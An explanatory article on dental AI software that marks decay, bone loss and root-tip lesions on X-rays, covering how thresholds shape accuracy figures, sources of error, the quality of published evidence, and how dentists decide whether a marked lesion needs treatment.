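# Dentists' oversight of clinical AI: the case for it, its limits and what it takes in practice

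## How dental AI works and what supervising it means

Dental AI is software that uses machine learning to find, measure or interpret disease from dental images or records. Most products in dental practices today work on X-rays. On the dentist's screen, they mark suspected tooth decay, bone loss around the roots or infection at a root tip. Language models, which produce text such as diagnoses and treatment plans, are a newer and separate kind of dental AI. Oversight, or supervision, means a qualified dentist reviews the software's output, can reject it, and is responsible for the decision. Professional bodies and most manufacturers ask for it. Whether oversight can work depends a good deal on what reaches the dentist's screen and what information is lost before then.

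### One X-ray, from sensor to screen

A bitewing is an X-ray that shows the upper and lower back teeth together. Dentists take it mainly to find decay between teeth, where they cannot see directly. Decay, or caries, removes mineral from the tooth, so more of the X-ray beam passes through and the decayed area looks darker than the healthy tooth around it. Dentists call a dark area like this a radiolucency.

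Overjet Caries Assist is an example of dental AI that marks suspected decay on X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the current version in March 2023, and the clearance summary describes how it works (FDA, 2023). The program first resizes the image, puts its pixel values on a common scale and classifies it as bitewing, periapical (a close view of a few whole teeth with their roots) or other. It doesn't process images in the "other" group any further. The next module identifies the teeth in the image and assigns pixels to each tooth number. Three segmentation models, which outline objects pixel by pixel, then trace the areas of suspected decay. The software overlays these outlines on the map of teeth to give each suspected lesion a tooth number, then draws them on the original X-ray. The dentist can filter, hide or edit the outlines, or add new ones.

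Each step depends on the one before. For instance, Overjet warns that if someone loads a left-side bitewing as a right-side one, both the tooth numbers and the decay predictions will be inaccurate.

The models that do the tracing are typically neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train them on X-rays that people have already annotated. The network produces an outline for each image, and the training program measures how far that outline is from the annotators' version and adjusts the values slightly to shrink the gap. After enough rounds, the network gives useful outlines on X-rays that were not in the training set. It learns what decay looks like from the annotators' outlines rather than from written rules, so it can also reproduce the annotators' habits. Outsiders often cannot learn much more than this about a given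 product. Naveed, Adnan and Umer (2025), in *Development trend of artificial intelligence (AI) in dentistry*, searched the FDA's records in December 2024 and found 52 dental AI devices. For 31 of them, the manufacturer had not disclosed the type of algorithm.

A network of this kind gives each suspected area a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer match to what annotators called decay. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of decay only if the developers have checked scores against outcomes and adjusted them. The software marks the areas that score above a cut-off, called the threshold, so changing the threshold can change the number of marks on the same X-ray even though the network is the same. If three tooth surfaces score 0.91, 0.55 and 0.38, the dentist sees two marks with the threshold at 0.5, three at 0.3 and one at 0.6.

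The FDA summary for Overjet does not state the threshold the company chose. When the screen shows outlines without scores, a surface that scored just below the threshold looks the same as one that scored close to zero.

Some products use other filters besides thresholds. Overjet trained its product not to predict decay where teeth overlap heavily in the image, because false marks are likely there, unless the dark area is still distinctly visible. Better Diagnostics Caries Assist, a competing product, runs a clean-up stage that removes outliers and marks it treats as incorrect, according to the copy of its FDA summary hosted by the consultancy Innolitics. If no marks remain, the screen shows a message that the software detected no suspected caries. This means only that no area passed both the threshold and the clean-up, so a dentist should not take it to mean that the teeth are sound.

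### Measuring how often the marks are right

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. A lower threshold catches more decay and puts more marks on healthy teeth; a higher one does the reverse. Researchers describe the result with three ratios, each built from counts of tooth surfaces (or of teeth, or whole images, depending on the study):

- Sensitivity = decayed surfaces marked ÷ all decayed surfaces
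- Specificity = healthy surfaces left unmarked ÷ all healthy surfaces
- Positive predictive value = decayed surfaces marked ÷ all surfaces marked

Overjet tested its software on 1,293 bitewings with 27,920 tooth surfaces and reported a sensitivity of 76.6% and a specificity of 99.1%. The table applies those rates to 10,000 surfaces, assuming that one in ten is decayed.

| | Decayed | Healthy | Total |
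|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 766 | 81 | 847 |
| Not marked | 234 | 8,919 | 9,153 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of marks that are right, is 766 ÷ 847, or about 90%. That figure depends heavily on the assumed share of surfaces that are decayed. If only one surface in a hundred is decayed, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, finds about 77 of the 100 decayed surfaces and puts about 89 marks on healthy ones, so the positive predictive value falls to 46%. A practice whose patients have little decay should therefore expect a larger share of wrong marks than one whose patients have a lot, even if both bought the same product.

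A specificity of 99.1% also allows more false marks than a reader might expect. With about 22 surfaces per image, as in Overjet's test set, bitewings with no decay would have roughly one false mark for every five images. A patient's set of four would average somewhat under one.

Published accuracy figures can fall at quite different points on this trade-off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Standard of Care in Dentistry* (Perry, Zoukhri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and professional standards, cites a pooled analysis of 21 studies of decay between teeth, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. At those rates, the software would miss decay on 60 of the same 10,000 surfaces instead of 234, but false marks would rise from 81 to 810. Only just over half of all marks would then be right, so a buyer can learn very little from a sensitivity quoted without its specificity.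 Lowering a threshold has this sort of effect, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the two sets of figures, because the pooled studies used other software, images and ways of counting.

Researchers calculate all of these ratios by scoring readings against a reference standard, which is the best available answer. For Overjet's test, three licensed US dentists labelled the images and an oral radiologist settled their disagreements. The software therefore marked 76.6% of the decay that this panel recognised. If the panel overlooked a real lesion and the software marked it, the test counted that mark as false. A panel working from X-rays alone also cannot identify anything the X-rays don't show. For some questions, researchers have a better reference standard. For example, a cone-beam CT (CBCT) scan, a three-dimensional X-ray of the teeth and jaws, can reveal infection at a root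 tip that a flat image hides.

### Who decides

There are three ways to divide the work between a dentist and software of this kind.

In the most cautious arrangement, the dentist decides every case and treats the AI's marks as extra information. Nothing happens to the patient until the dentist has reviewed that patient's images and reached a conclusion.

A looser arrangement lets the AI act without a dentist seeing each case first, while a dentist monitors the system. For example, the software might send patients away until their next routine visit if it marks nothing on their bitewings. A dentist would check a sample of those cases each month and step in if the error rate climbed.

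The AI can also decide alone, with no dentist checking cases before or after. This arrangement and the monitored one both count as autonomous AI, because a diagnosis or treatment decision takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case. Writers on dental imaging also call software "autonomous" when it analyses an image without a person tracing anything by hand, but such software can still leave every decision to the dentist.

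Companies sell current dental X-ray products as aids. Overjet's stated purpose is to give the dentist additional information about a suspect surface, and the company says the product does not replace the dentist's complete review. The wording had hardly changed by 15 July 2026, when the FDA cleared Better Diagnostics Dental Assist, which measures bone levels and marks findings such as calculus (hardened plaque) and periapical radiolucencies. In the clearance summary (FDA, 2026), its maker states that the software makes no diagnosis or treatment recommendation, that dentists should not use its output as their primary interpretation, and that they can accept or reject each annotation. The same summary quotes the stated purpose of an older rival, Second Opinion, which Pearl offers as a "second reader".

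Labeling a dental AI product as an aid shows how the manufacturer intends dentists to use it, but is weak evidence about how it would perform without them. Innolitics' *The Dental AI Revolution* (2025) examined 44 dental AI clearances and found "assist" in 54.5% of the summaries and "aid in" in 27.3%. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes this phrasing as a deliberate regulatory strategy. A manufacturer that calls its product an aid has an easier route to market.

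The first arrangement may be hardest to maintain in remote monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Service Provision* (2025), an evidence review for the General Dental Council (GDC), the UK regulator of dental professionals, lists smartphone apps that analyse pictures of the mouth among the main uses of AI in real patient care. Such an app can process an image before any clinician has looked at it. How the service is set up determines whether a dentist then reviews every case or only those the app flags, and therefore which arrangement applies to the patient.

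### What the dentist has to judge

When a dentist does decide each case, a mark on the screen raises three questions. Take an outline between two lower molars.

The dentist first has to decide whether the finding is real, because the shadow may be decay or may come from two teeth overlapping in the X-ray. The dentist then has to judge what the finding means for this patient. A shallow shadow that has looked the same for six years, in someone with no other decay, should be read differently from a new one in someone with four other lesions. Finally, the dentist has to choose whether to leave the tooth alone, apply fluoride and take another X-ray later, or drill.

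Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value show only how reliably software identifies real findings. Software could match the reference standard on every tooth surface and still give no guidance on whether to drill. Overjet's statement of purpose reflects this limit by leaving the dentist to consider the patient's history and the clinical examination. The image-processing steps in the summary use neither.

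Judging the marks also answers only part of the first question, because supervising the software includes reading the parts of the X-ray that it left unmarked. In the table above, a dentist who accepts or rejects every mark has examined only 847 surfaces. The 234 decayed surfaces that the software missed are among the other 9,153. This is presumably why Better Diagnostics tells dentists to read the unannotated originals alongside the annotated images.

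### How much of this is in use

US dentists seem to divide the work at about the same place as the product labels. The American Dental Association (ADA) surveyed them in the second quarter of 2026. ADA Health Policy Institute's *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient, but Draw the Line* (2026) reports that 43.3% used AI for at least one task and another 26.4% planned to. About 30% do not use it and never intend to, according to Becker's Dental's *30% of dentists plan to never use AI*. The sample was 552 dentists in private practice, according to Dental Tribune's *Dentists turn to AI but hold back on treatment recommendations*.

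The 43.3% includes uses unrelated to diagnosis, such as insurance checks, social media and front-desk software. The more relevant figure for oversight of clinical AI is the 22.8% who use it for imaging and diagnostics. A further 25.4% plan to. Fewer than 5% use it for treatment recommendations, and 82.6% have no plans to. In comments to the ADA Health Policy Institute, one dentist wrote that X-rays still need a review without the software because it makes mistakes. Another, who had tried the software, put its accuracy at about 30%, but this is one person's impression rather than a measurement.

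The panel is open to any dentist in active practice who wants to join, so the respondents may not be typical. Perry and colleagues give a lower figure than the survey's 43.3%, with about 35% of US dentists having AI tools in their practice workflows, while the ADA institute notes that other published research finds greater use than its survey did. Evidence is scarcer outside the United States and China. The GDC review found 45 studies of AI in real dental care since 2020, of which 18 came from China, 13 from the United States and none from the UK.

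Counts of cleared devices vary even more, mostly because people count different things. (Clearance generally rests on showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.) Naveed and colleagues found 52 devices by December 2024, including 25 for oral radiology and many for implant and regenerative work. In *FDA-Approved AI Solutions in Dental Imaging*, Shujaat, Aljadaan and colleagues (2025) counted only standalone, cloud-based imaging products and found 29, from 13 companies, through July 2025. Innolitics counted 44 clearances from May 2021 to December 2025, 18 of them in 2025. The firm used AI to identify the devices and says some of its numbers may be slightly off.

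The most recent count is in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026), which analysed the FDA's whole list of AI-enabled devices, with decisions up to June 2026. Of the 1,614 authorisations it found, only seven had the dental panel as lead reviewer. This figure is much lower than the other counts because the FDA classes software such as Overjet's under radiology, so most dental X-ray products are among the 1,230 radiology entries. Together, the counts suggest that several dozen dental AI products have clearance in the United States. The three dental counts all stop before 2026, so they omit Better Diagnostics Dental Assist, which has since joined the market.

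## The errors dental AI makes on X-rays

Many of dental AI's errors originate in the X-ray itself. A bitewing reduces a row of teeth to a two-dimensional greyscale image, in which decay is only one of several things that appear as dark patches. The software classifies a patch by its appearance and has no separate information about its cause.

### Why healthy teeth get marked

Overlap between neighbouring teeth is a common cause of error. Where the teeth overlap in the image, their outer layers add up to a bright zone, and the strip beside it can look dark by contrast. Dentists try to aim the beam straight through the contact between the teeth, but this often fails because teeth sit at different angles, the dental arch curves, and the film or the X-ray tube may be slightly out of line (Boldt, Schuster and colleagues, 2024, *Developing the Benchmark*).

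Healthy teeth also have a dark band at the neck on X-rays, which dentists call cervical burnout. The band lies between the edge of the enamel (the hard outer layer of the crown) and the crest of the jawbone. More of the beam gets through there because there is no enamel or bone to absorb some of it. The band can look very much like decay on the root.

Some older filling resins, and some of the thin layers under a filling, also look dark because they let X-rays through much as a cavity does. Manufacturers now add dense minerals to most tooth-coloured filling materials so that they show up white. Human readers also have trouble with holes that aren't decay. Boldt and colleagues drilled round defects into 50 sound extracted teeth and asked 30 examiners, a mix of dentists and students, to read the X-rays. The examiners told drilled defects from real decay in only 54.6% of cases.

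Accuracy studies generally report false marks only as a total, so they can't show how many come from overlap, burnout or fillings.

### Why disease goes unmarked

Early decay is hard to see on an X-ray because the tooth has lost so little mineral. A small enamel lesion takes up only a fraction of the beam's path through the tooth from cheek to tongue. Lesions that have reached the dentine, the softer tissue under the enamel, are usually larger and darker. In *Performance evaluation of AI-based caries detection technology and its educational training module*, Caldwell, Parekh and colleagues (2026) reported that Overjet Caries Assist found 69% of enamel lesions and 91% of dentine lesions. Boldt's examiners, working without AI, showed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, they scored 0.814 on the deepest lesions and 0.236 on one class of enamel lesion.

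A badly angled X-ray can also hide a lesion behind healthy tooth tissue. The review *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* found that AI performed worse on images that were tilted, low-quality or affected by artefacts. In one study it covers, sensitivity for enamel decay was more than twice as high on bitewings as on periapical X-rays. Small tilts may matter less. Boldt and colleagues took each X-ray from seven angles, up to 8 degrees off centre, and found no significant effect on their human examiners.

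Existing fillings also make decay harder for AI to detect. Shujaat and colleagues summarise the FDA file for an earlier version of Overjet Caries Assist, in which sensitivity was 74.4% for new decay and 62.5% for decay next to a filling. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in periapical radiography* notes that overlying anatomy can obscure a lesion at the root tip, and that early disease may not show on the X-ray at all.

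Neural networks need many examples to learn to recognize a condition, so they tend to miss rare ones. Most products also mark only a fixed list of findings. Software designed to detect only decay won't mark a jaw cyst of any size, and the cyst won't count as a miss when the software is tested for its accuracy on decay.

### Recent tests of the software alone

One of the most detailed independent tests of AI on bitewings is *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* (Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues, April 2026). It tested Diagnocat, a commercial product that has no FDA clearance for clinical use in the United States, on 100 bitewings from a university clinic in Cyprus. A specialist in fillings and a radiologist each read all 1,540 surfaces where teeth face their neighbours, then settled their disagreements together. They found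 decay on 193 surfaces. At its default threshold of 50%, the software marked 141 of those and missed 52. It also marked 77 surfaces that the experts considered healthy.

More than a third of Diagnocat's marks were therefore wrong. It made about three false marks for every four bitewings and missed about one lesion for every two bitewings. The images were also fairly easy, because some of the main causes of error were largely absent. The researchers had left out any with overlapping contacts, incorrect angulation or large metal restorations in the way.

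The paper is inconsistent in two places. It gives a positive predictive value of about 40% for enamel and for dentine lesions separately, but the counts behind those figures add up to 347 marks, when the software marked only 218 surfaces, so the combined figures are safer to use. The paper also concludes that Diagnocat tends to mark too much, but it gives the p-value as 0.088 in the results and 0.04 in the discussion, and only the second is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

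Pearl's Second Opinion did better at finding decay in *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* (Ibraheem, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted without the manufacturer. The study used 300 periapical X-rays showing 1,030 teeth, which radiologists had labelled. The software found 721 of 792 decayed teeth and wrongly marked 31 of 238 healthy ones as decayed. For lesions at the root tip, its sensitivity was 86.6% and its specificity was 98.3%.

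The table compares these results with figures that Giannakopoulos and colleagues cite from two earlier meta-analyses of decay on bitewings. The first meta-analysis has the same pooled figures as the analysis of 21 studies discussed earlier.

| Source | What it covers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannakopoulos and colleagues | Diagnocat, decay by surface | 73.1% | 94.3% |
| Ibraheem and colleagues | Second Opinion, decay by tooth | 91.0% | 87.0% |
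| Caldwell and colleagues | Overjet, enamel decay by surface | 69% | 99% |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Overjet, dentine decay by surface | 91% | 98% |
| First meta-analysis | Various AI systems | 94% | 91% |
| Second meta-analysis | Various AI systems | 87% | 89% |

On the 1,540 surfaces in the Cyprus test, Diagnocat missed 52 lesions and marked 77 healthy surfaces. Software with the sensitivity and specificity reported in the first meta-analysis would have missed about 12 lesions but marked about 121 healthy surfaces. Diagnocat's default threshold may therefore explain part of its lower sensitivity. Giannakopoulos and colleagues suggest that their strict reference standard and real-world images also contributed. The strict standard is a plausible cause, but the researchers' exclusions made the images less typical of daily practice than "real-world" suggests.

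Pooled figures also hide a wide spread in accuracy. *From remote screening to precision prevention* (Iglesias-Pérez, Gallo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) cites an overview of 116 systematic reviews with a pooled sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 93% across dental diagnosis. It also cites a review of 20 decay studies in which sensitivity ranged from 44% to 86%. A buyer can't tell from a pooled figure where in that range a particular product falls.

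### Why published accuracy can mislead

Nearly all of these tests use expert labels as the correct answers, but experts disagree. In the Cyprus study, at least one of the two readers initially saw decay on 216 surfaces, but they agreed on only 154. They settled the other 62 by discussion, using only the X-rays.

Boldt and colleagues X-rayed teeth, then cut the decayed ones into thin sections to check the examiners' readings. The examiners had a specificity of 95.6% but a sensitivity of 56.5%, so they missed more than four in ten lesions. An expert panel might do better.

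In *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025) measured how much higher models score when their test labels come from the same source as their training labels. They trained seven research models on X-rays of extracted teeth that were either sound or had early decay. Six models learned from dentists' labels, and the seventh from labels that an experienced dentist had made on micro-CT scans, which show a tooth's interior in fine detail. The researchers tested each of the six twice, once against the kind of label it had learned from and once against the micro-CT labels. All six had higher sensitivity against the dentists' labels. The best of them, trained on three dentists' joint decisions, had a sensitivity of 44% against those decisions and 33% against micro-CT.

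Better labels did not solve the problem. The model trained on micro-CT labels had a sensitivity of only 29%, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the seven models, although the study had limited statistical power to detect a difference. The most likely reason is that many early lesions barely show on an X-ray. These low percentages don't apply to commercial products, because the study tested research models on early lesions only.

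The choice of cases can also make software look more accurate. In Ibraheem's test, 77% of the teeth had decay, and 96% of the software's decay marks were right. If only one tooth in ten had decay, about 44% of the marks would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. The researchers also excluded X-rays that were difficult to assess, which may be the ones where a dentist would most like a second opinion.

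Measured sensitivity also depends on whether it is calculated per image or per lesion. Overjet's product for root-tip lesions has an image-level sensitivity of 89.8% in its FDA file, but it found only 66.4% of the individual lesion areas. An advertisement could truthfully quote the higher figure.

Manufacturers helped produce much of the evidence. The Overjet study by Caldwell and colleagues lists Overjet among its author affiliations. An experienced radiologist trained its two readers, a radiology resident and a fourth-year dental student, on five cases. The readers examined each image, switched the software on and then recorded which of its marks were right, so they knew which answers were the software's. They also left out surfaces with 50% overlap or more. The results may still be right, but a study by an independent team with blinded radiologists would provide stronger evidence.

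Some publications may also add less evidence than they appear to. The 2026 article *Diagnostic Accuracy of Novel AI-Based Software in the Detection of Dental Caries* reports a sensitivity of 89.2% and a specificity of 99.5% for Better Diagnostics Caries Assist on bitewings. Shujaat and colleagues list the same figures from the company's FDA file, and the periapical figures also match, so the article probably describes the company's original test rather than a second one.

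### Independent checks and new settings

For most cleared products, even that much was missing from the journals. Shujaat and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of the 29 products on their list, up to July 2025. Twenty had none, including every product from Overjet and VideaHealth. Much of the published research concerned software for orthodontic measurements or 3D models. Only three products that mark disease on X-rays had any studies, with nine between them. (The Overjet study by Caldwell and colleagues came out later.)

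Cleared products have been tested, but the manufacturers supply the results, which aren't always as strong as a buyer might assume. The FDA cleared VideaHealth's Dental Assist after laboratory testing in which it met the acceptance criteria for every finding except caries specificity. The file for VideaHealth's Caries Assist gives a positive predictive value of 59.5%, so about two in five of its marks were wrong.

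The wider research literature also has few external tests, which use images from somewhere other than the clinics that supplied the training data. Ardila, Vivares-Builes and Pineda-Vélez (2026), in *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation*, cite a review of 45 studies on decay, none of which had validated its model on external data. Their own search, up to May 2026, found 15 studies that had tested dental imaging AI beyond its original setting, for tasks that ranged from assessing decay to measuring tooth width. Iglesias-Pérez and colleagues describe a review of 23 studies of AI on bitewings, all of which had a high risk of bias in at least one area, such as how the researchers chose patients or set the reference standard.

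Studies in other branches of medicine suggest why external tests matter. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies and found lower performance on external data in all of them. The drop was sometimes slight, but in the worst case specificity fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested the software on older trauma patients, while sensitivity hardly changed. Equipment can matter as much as patients. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, a chest X-ray model's score for separating sick from healthy patients fell by 9.8% when researchers tested it on the same make of machine at a second hospital. On another manufacturer's machines there, which convert X-ray exposure into brightness differently, the score fell by 33.5% and the model did no better than chance.

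Dental products show smaller differences between sensors, at least in their manufacturers' own tests. Specificity for Overjet's root-tip product ranged from 79.3% on Gendex sensors to 89.1% on Schick sensors. For every 100 images without a lesion, that means about 21 false alarms on Gendex and 11 on Schick. A practice can find out how its own equipment compares only by testing the software on its own images.

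There is less evidence on how accuracy varies between groups of patients. Better Diagnostics Caries Assist had a sensitivity of at least 88% on bitewings in every age group tested. Children's X-rays are harder to read for software trained mainly on adults' X-rays, because baby teeth are smaller and have thinner enamel. Iglesias-Pérez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI in children's dentistry in which sensitivity ranged from 20% to 100%, although the studies covered very different tasks. Overjet's product for children aged 4 to 11 had a sensitivity of 83.9% in its FDA file, so training on children's X-rays seems to help. Accuracy often can't be compared across ethnic groups because many datasets include little demographic information, so a product could perform worse for some patients without anyone noticing.

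### From one surface to a whole mouth

Specificity describes a single surface, but dentists examine many surfaces in each patient. If the software has a specificity of s on each surface and the patient has n healthy surfaces, each of those has a 1 − s chance of a false mark, so the expected number of false marks is n(1 − s). If the errors are independent, the chance that every healthy surface stays unmarked is sⁿ, and the chance of at least one false mark is 1 − sⁿ.

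At a specificity of 95%, an AI checking 28 healthy surfaces would make 1.4 false marks on average and have a 76% chance of making at least one. Two bitewings in the Cyprus test showed about that many healthy surfaces. The table repeats the calculation for the two specificities measured for Diagnocat and Overjet, and for twice as many surfaces.

| Specificity per surface | False marks expected, 28 surfaces | Chance of at least one | False marks expected, 56 surfaces | Chance of at least one |
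|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.3% (Diagnocat) | 1.6 | 81% | 3.2 | 96% |
| 95% | 1.4 | 76% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 99.1% (Overjet's FDA test) | 0.25 | 22% | 0.5 | 40% |

A dentist should expect a false mark in most patients at 94.3%, but in only a minority at 99.1%.

Missed lesions add up in the same way. If a patient has three decayed surfaces, Diagnocat, with a sensitivity of 73.1%, has only a 39% chance of marking all three.

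Treating errors as independent is only an approximation, because surfaces in one mouth share sources of error. A poor exposure affects the whole image, one overlapping contact darkens two facing surfaces, and the same surface may appear on two neighbouring bitewings. False marks therefore tend to cluster in some patients. The average stays at 1.4 per patient, but fewer than 76% of patients will have a false mark, and those who do will have more of them. In the extreme case, 5% of patients would have false marks on all 28 surfaces and everyone else would have none. Giannakopoulos and colleagues allowed for this clustering when they calculated the uncertainty range for Diagnocat's sensitivity, which was 66% to 80%.

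### Which errors a second look can catch

A dentist can catch some of these errors by looking at the same X-ray again. Overlap usually shows as a bright zone where two teeth cross. Cervical burnout tends to stop at the edge of the enamel and at the bone, and often appears on several neighbouring teeth. A dentist who reads the unmarked parts of the image will find plainly visible lesions that the software missed. They can also catch a jaw cyst that a caries product ignores, as long as they look beyond the teeth.

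Correcting other errors requires information that the X-ray doesn't contain. The patient's records may show that a dark area is an old filling. If overlap completely hides the contact between two teeth, the dentist needs to take another X-ray from a better angle or examine the teeth directly. A CBCT scan can help at the root tips, but the dentist needs a specific reason to expose the patient to the extra radiation, and Giannakopoulos and colleagues advise against using it routinely for decay.

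The early lesions that showed on micro-CT or under the microscope, but not on the X-ray, are the hardest to catch. Neither the software nor a dentist rereading the X-ray can be expected to find them reliably. Some will be visible when the dentist dries and examines the tooth, and others will show only on a later X-ray, once they have grown.

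## From a marked X-ray to a decision to treat

Once a dentist has ruled out overlap, burnout and old fillings, a mark between two teeth probably means one of them has lost mineral there. That alone isn't a reason to drill, because early decay can stop, and sometimes partly reverse, if the patient keeps the area clean and uses fluoride. *Evidence-based clinical practice guideline on nonrestorative treatments for carious lesions* (2018) contains the ADA's recommendations for treating decay without fillings.

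The right treatment depends on how deep the decay goes, whether the tooth surface has broken, whether the decay is still active and how likely the patient is to develop more. A bitewing X-ray gives a fair idea of the depth but much less about the rest.

### What the dentist needs to know about decay

Dentists grade decay on a bitewing by how far the shadow reaches into the tooth. E1 and E2 are the outer and inner halves of the enamel, and D1, D2 and D3 are the outer, middle and inner thirds of the dentine. Depth matters partly because it gives a rough idea of whether the surface has broken. Plaque builds up in a hole between two teeth, where a brush or floss can't remove it, so the decay usually continues and the tooth usually needs a filling. If the surface is intact, cleaning and fluoride have a good chance of stopping the decay.

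*Resin Infiltration in the Conservative Management of Incipient Dental Caries* (Santos and Santos, 2026) describes a study of 1,717 surfaces between adults' teeth that compared the depth of decay with whether the surface had broken. The researchers temporarily separated the teeth to look at each surface directly. The last column of the table, derived from the study's results, gives the number of intact surfaces a dentist would fill for every broken one if they filled all the decay at that depth.

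| Depth on the X-ray | Surfaces with a hole | Intact surfaces filled for every broken one |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.2% | about 500 |
| E2 | 6.1% | about 15 |
| D1 | 14.8% | about 6 |
| D2 | 50.0% | 1 |
| D3 | 61.5% | 0.6 |

Other studies have found holes more often. *Detection, Diagnosis, and Monitoring of Early Caries* cites research in which about one in three D1 lesions had broken through, and older studies in which every lesion in the inner half of the dentine had broken through. The rates in the table may therefore be too low for some groups of patients, but most D1 surfaces were intact in both the table and the cited D1 research.

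The ADA and three other guideline groups recommend treating D1 decay without a filling, according to *Clinical practice guideline adaptation for risk-based caries management*, which adapted their advice for Iran. The Iranian panel accepted the recommendation for low-risk patients, with some disagreement, but rejected it for medium-risk ones. It worried mainly that patients in Iran often miss follow-up visits, so the decay could reach the pulp before a dentist saw it again. The ADA's separate guideline for decay that does need a filling still leaves dentists to use their clinical judgment, according to ADA News' *ADA releases new clinical practice guideline on caries restorations*.

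To judge whether decay is active, a dentist cleans and dries the tooth, then looks at and feels the surface. Active early decay tends to be chalky, matte and rough, while inactive decay tends to be smooth and shiny. Surfaces between teeth are difficult to examine this way, so dentists also compare X-rays taken over several years. If a shadow hasn't grown in that time, the decay is probably inactive.

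The patient's risk depends on past decay, diet, fluoride, saliva and how well they clean their teeth. Santos and Santos stress that risk changes the threshold for treatment but doesn't replace an examination of the tooth itself. A dentist might only monitor an intact, inactive lesion in a low-risk patient. If the lesion is active and the patient's risk is high, the dentist might use resin infiltration, which seals the porous enamel with a thin liquid resin and needs no drilling. The resin doesn't show up on X-rays, so the decay still looks untreated. AI software would presumably go on marking it, and only the patient's records would show that a dentist had treated it.

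Many dentists drill earlier than these recommendations suggest. Santos and Santos cite a survey of nearly 3,700 dentists in several countries. Most would start invasive treatment well before the recommended threshold, particularly in low-risk patients. In a Dutch study, *The relationship between self-reported preventive and curative orientations of dentists*, 57% of dentists would fill decay between the teeth at D1 or earlier in a low-risk patient, and 97% would do so in a high-risk patient.

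Software that finds more early decay helps patients whose dentists respond with fluoride and monitoring, but it could harm patients whose dentists fill any decay they find. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* points out that researchers have given this risk little attention, although some trials have now looked at dentists' treatment choices.

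### One mark, two patients

Suppose the software correctly marks an E2 lesion between two molars in each of two adults.

One patient has had no new decay for ten years, uses fluoride toothpaste and comes to every check-up. Bitewings from two and four years ago show the same shadow at the same depth. The decay is probably inactive, so the dentist leaves the tooth alone, advises the patient to keep cleaning between the teeth and checks the shadow again on the next routine bitewing.

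The other patient has a dry mouth from medication, has sugary drinks throughout the day and has developed three new lesions since last year. There is no earlier X-ray of this surface. The dentist places a small elastic ring between the molars to move them slightly apart. A few days later, the dentist finds a hole with plaque in it and fills the tooth. The filling won't prevent decay elsewhere, so the patient also needs stronger fluoride, fewer sugary drinks and more frequent check-ups.

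The hole is the main reason for the filling. If the surface had been intact, the dentist could have chosen fluoride or resin infiltration, even for this patient. The patient's high risk was a reason to separate the teeth and check for a hole, even though only about one E2 lesion in 16 had one in the study above.

Schuhmacher (2026), Pearl's own director of clinical AI, makes much the same point about identical X-rays in *Dentistry's Trust Problem*. She writes that she might monitor a small area of decay in someone who attends regularly and has a stable history, but might recommend immediate treatment if the patient had extensive decay and hadn't seen a dentist for years.

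### Gum disease and shadows at the root tip

For gum disease, software can measure bone levels on an X-ray and mark calculus. Bone loss shows that the disease was active at some point, but the bone usually stays low even after treatment has stopped the disease. To check whether the disease is active now, a dentist or hygienist slides a thin, ruled probe between the gum and the tooth, usually at six points around each tooth. The probe goes in up to about 3 mm in a healthy mouth. Deeper pockets that bleed suggest active disease, which may need deep cleaning to remove deposits from the roots below the gum line.

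Pocket depth and bleeding can each mislead. Swollen gums can make a pocket measure deeper even though no bone has been lost, and smoking can reduce bleeding in someone with serious disease, so clinicians read both alongside the bone level. Calculus on an X-ray is a reason to clean the teeth, but it can't show that the patient needs a deep cleaning.

A dark area at a root tip often means the pulp has died and infection has reached the bone. It can also be a scar, bone that is still healing after root canal treatment, a normal opening for a nerve or one of several bone conditions unrelated to infection. The dentist asks about pain and swelling, taps the tooth and looks for a spot on the gum where pus drains. They also touch the tooth with something very cold to see whether the nerve responds.

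No response to cold, together with a shadow at the root tip, supports root canal treatment. A normal response suggests another cause, in which case root canal treatment would remove a healthy pulp and leave the real problem untreated. The test can be wrong, particularly in older teeth and teeth with several roots, so dentists compare the response with that of neighbouring teeth. If the tooth has already had root canal treatment, there is no pulp to test, so the dentist relies on symptoms, although an infection can be painless, and on whether the shadow has shrunk since earlier X-rays.

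### What mistakes cost

Drilling is irreversible. Fillings also wear out, and each replacement tends to be larger, so one early filling can commit a patient to repeated treatment. Early enamel decay usually takes years to deepen, if it deepens at all, so a dentist who wrongly decides to wait can normally correct the mistake at a later visit, as long as the patient comes back.

These unequal costs affect how sure a dentist should be before drilling. Let p be the chance that a tooth needs a filling, O the harm of filling a tooth that doesn't need it, and U the harm of leaving one that does until the next visit. Filling does less harm on average when

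p × U > (1 − p) × O, or p > O ÷ (O + U)

If an unnecessary filling is four times as harmful as a delayed one, the dentist should drill only when p is above 80%. Assuming a filling is necessary only when there is a hole, E2 decay is far below that threshold, at 6.1% in the study above. A delay is more serious for D3 decay, because the patient could end up needing root canal treatment or losing the tooth. If the two harms are equal, the threshold falls to 50%, and the 61.5% rate for D3 is above it. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show why a single cut-off doesn't work for all decay. They also help to explain why separating the teeth can be worthwhile at D2, where the chance of a hole is 50% based on the X-ray alone.

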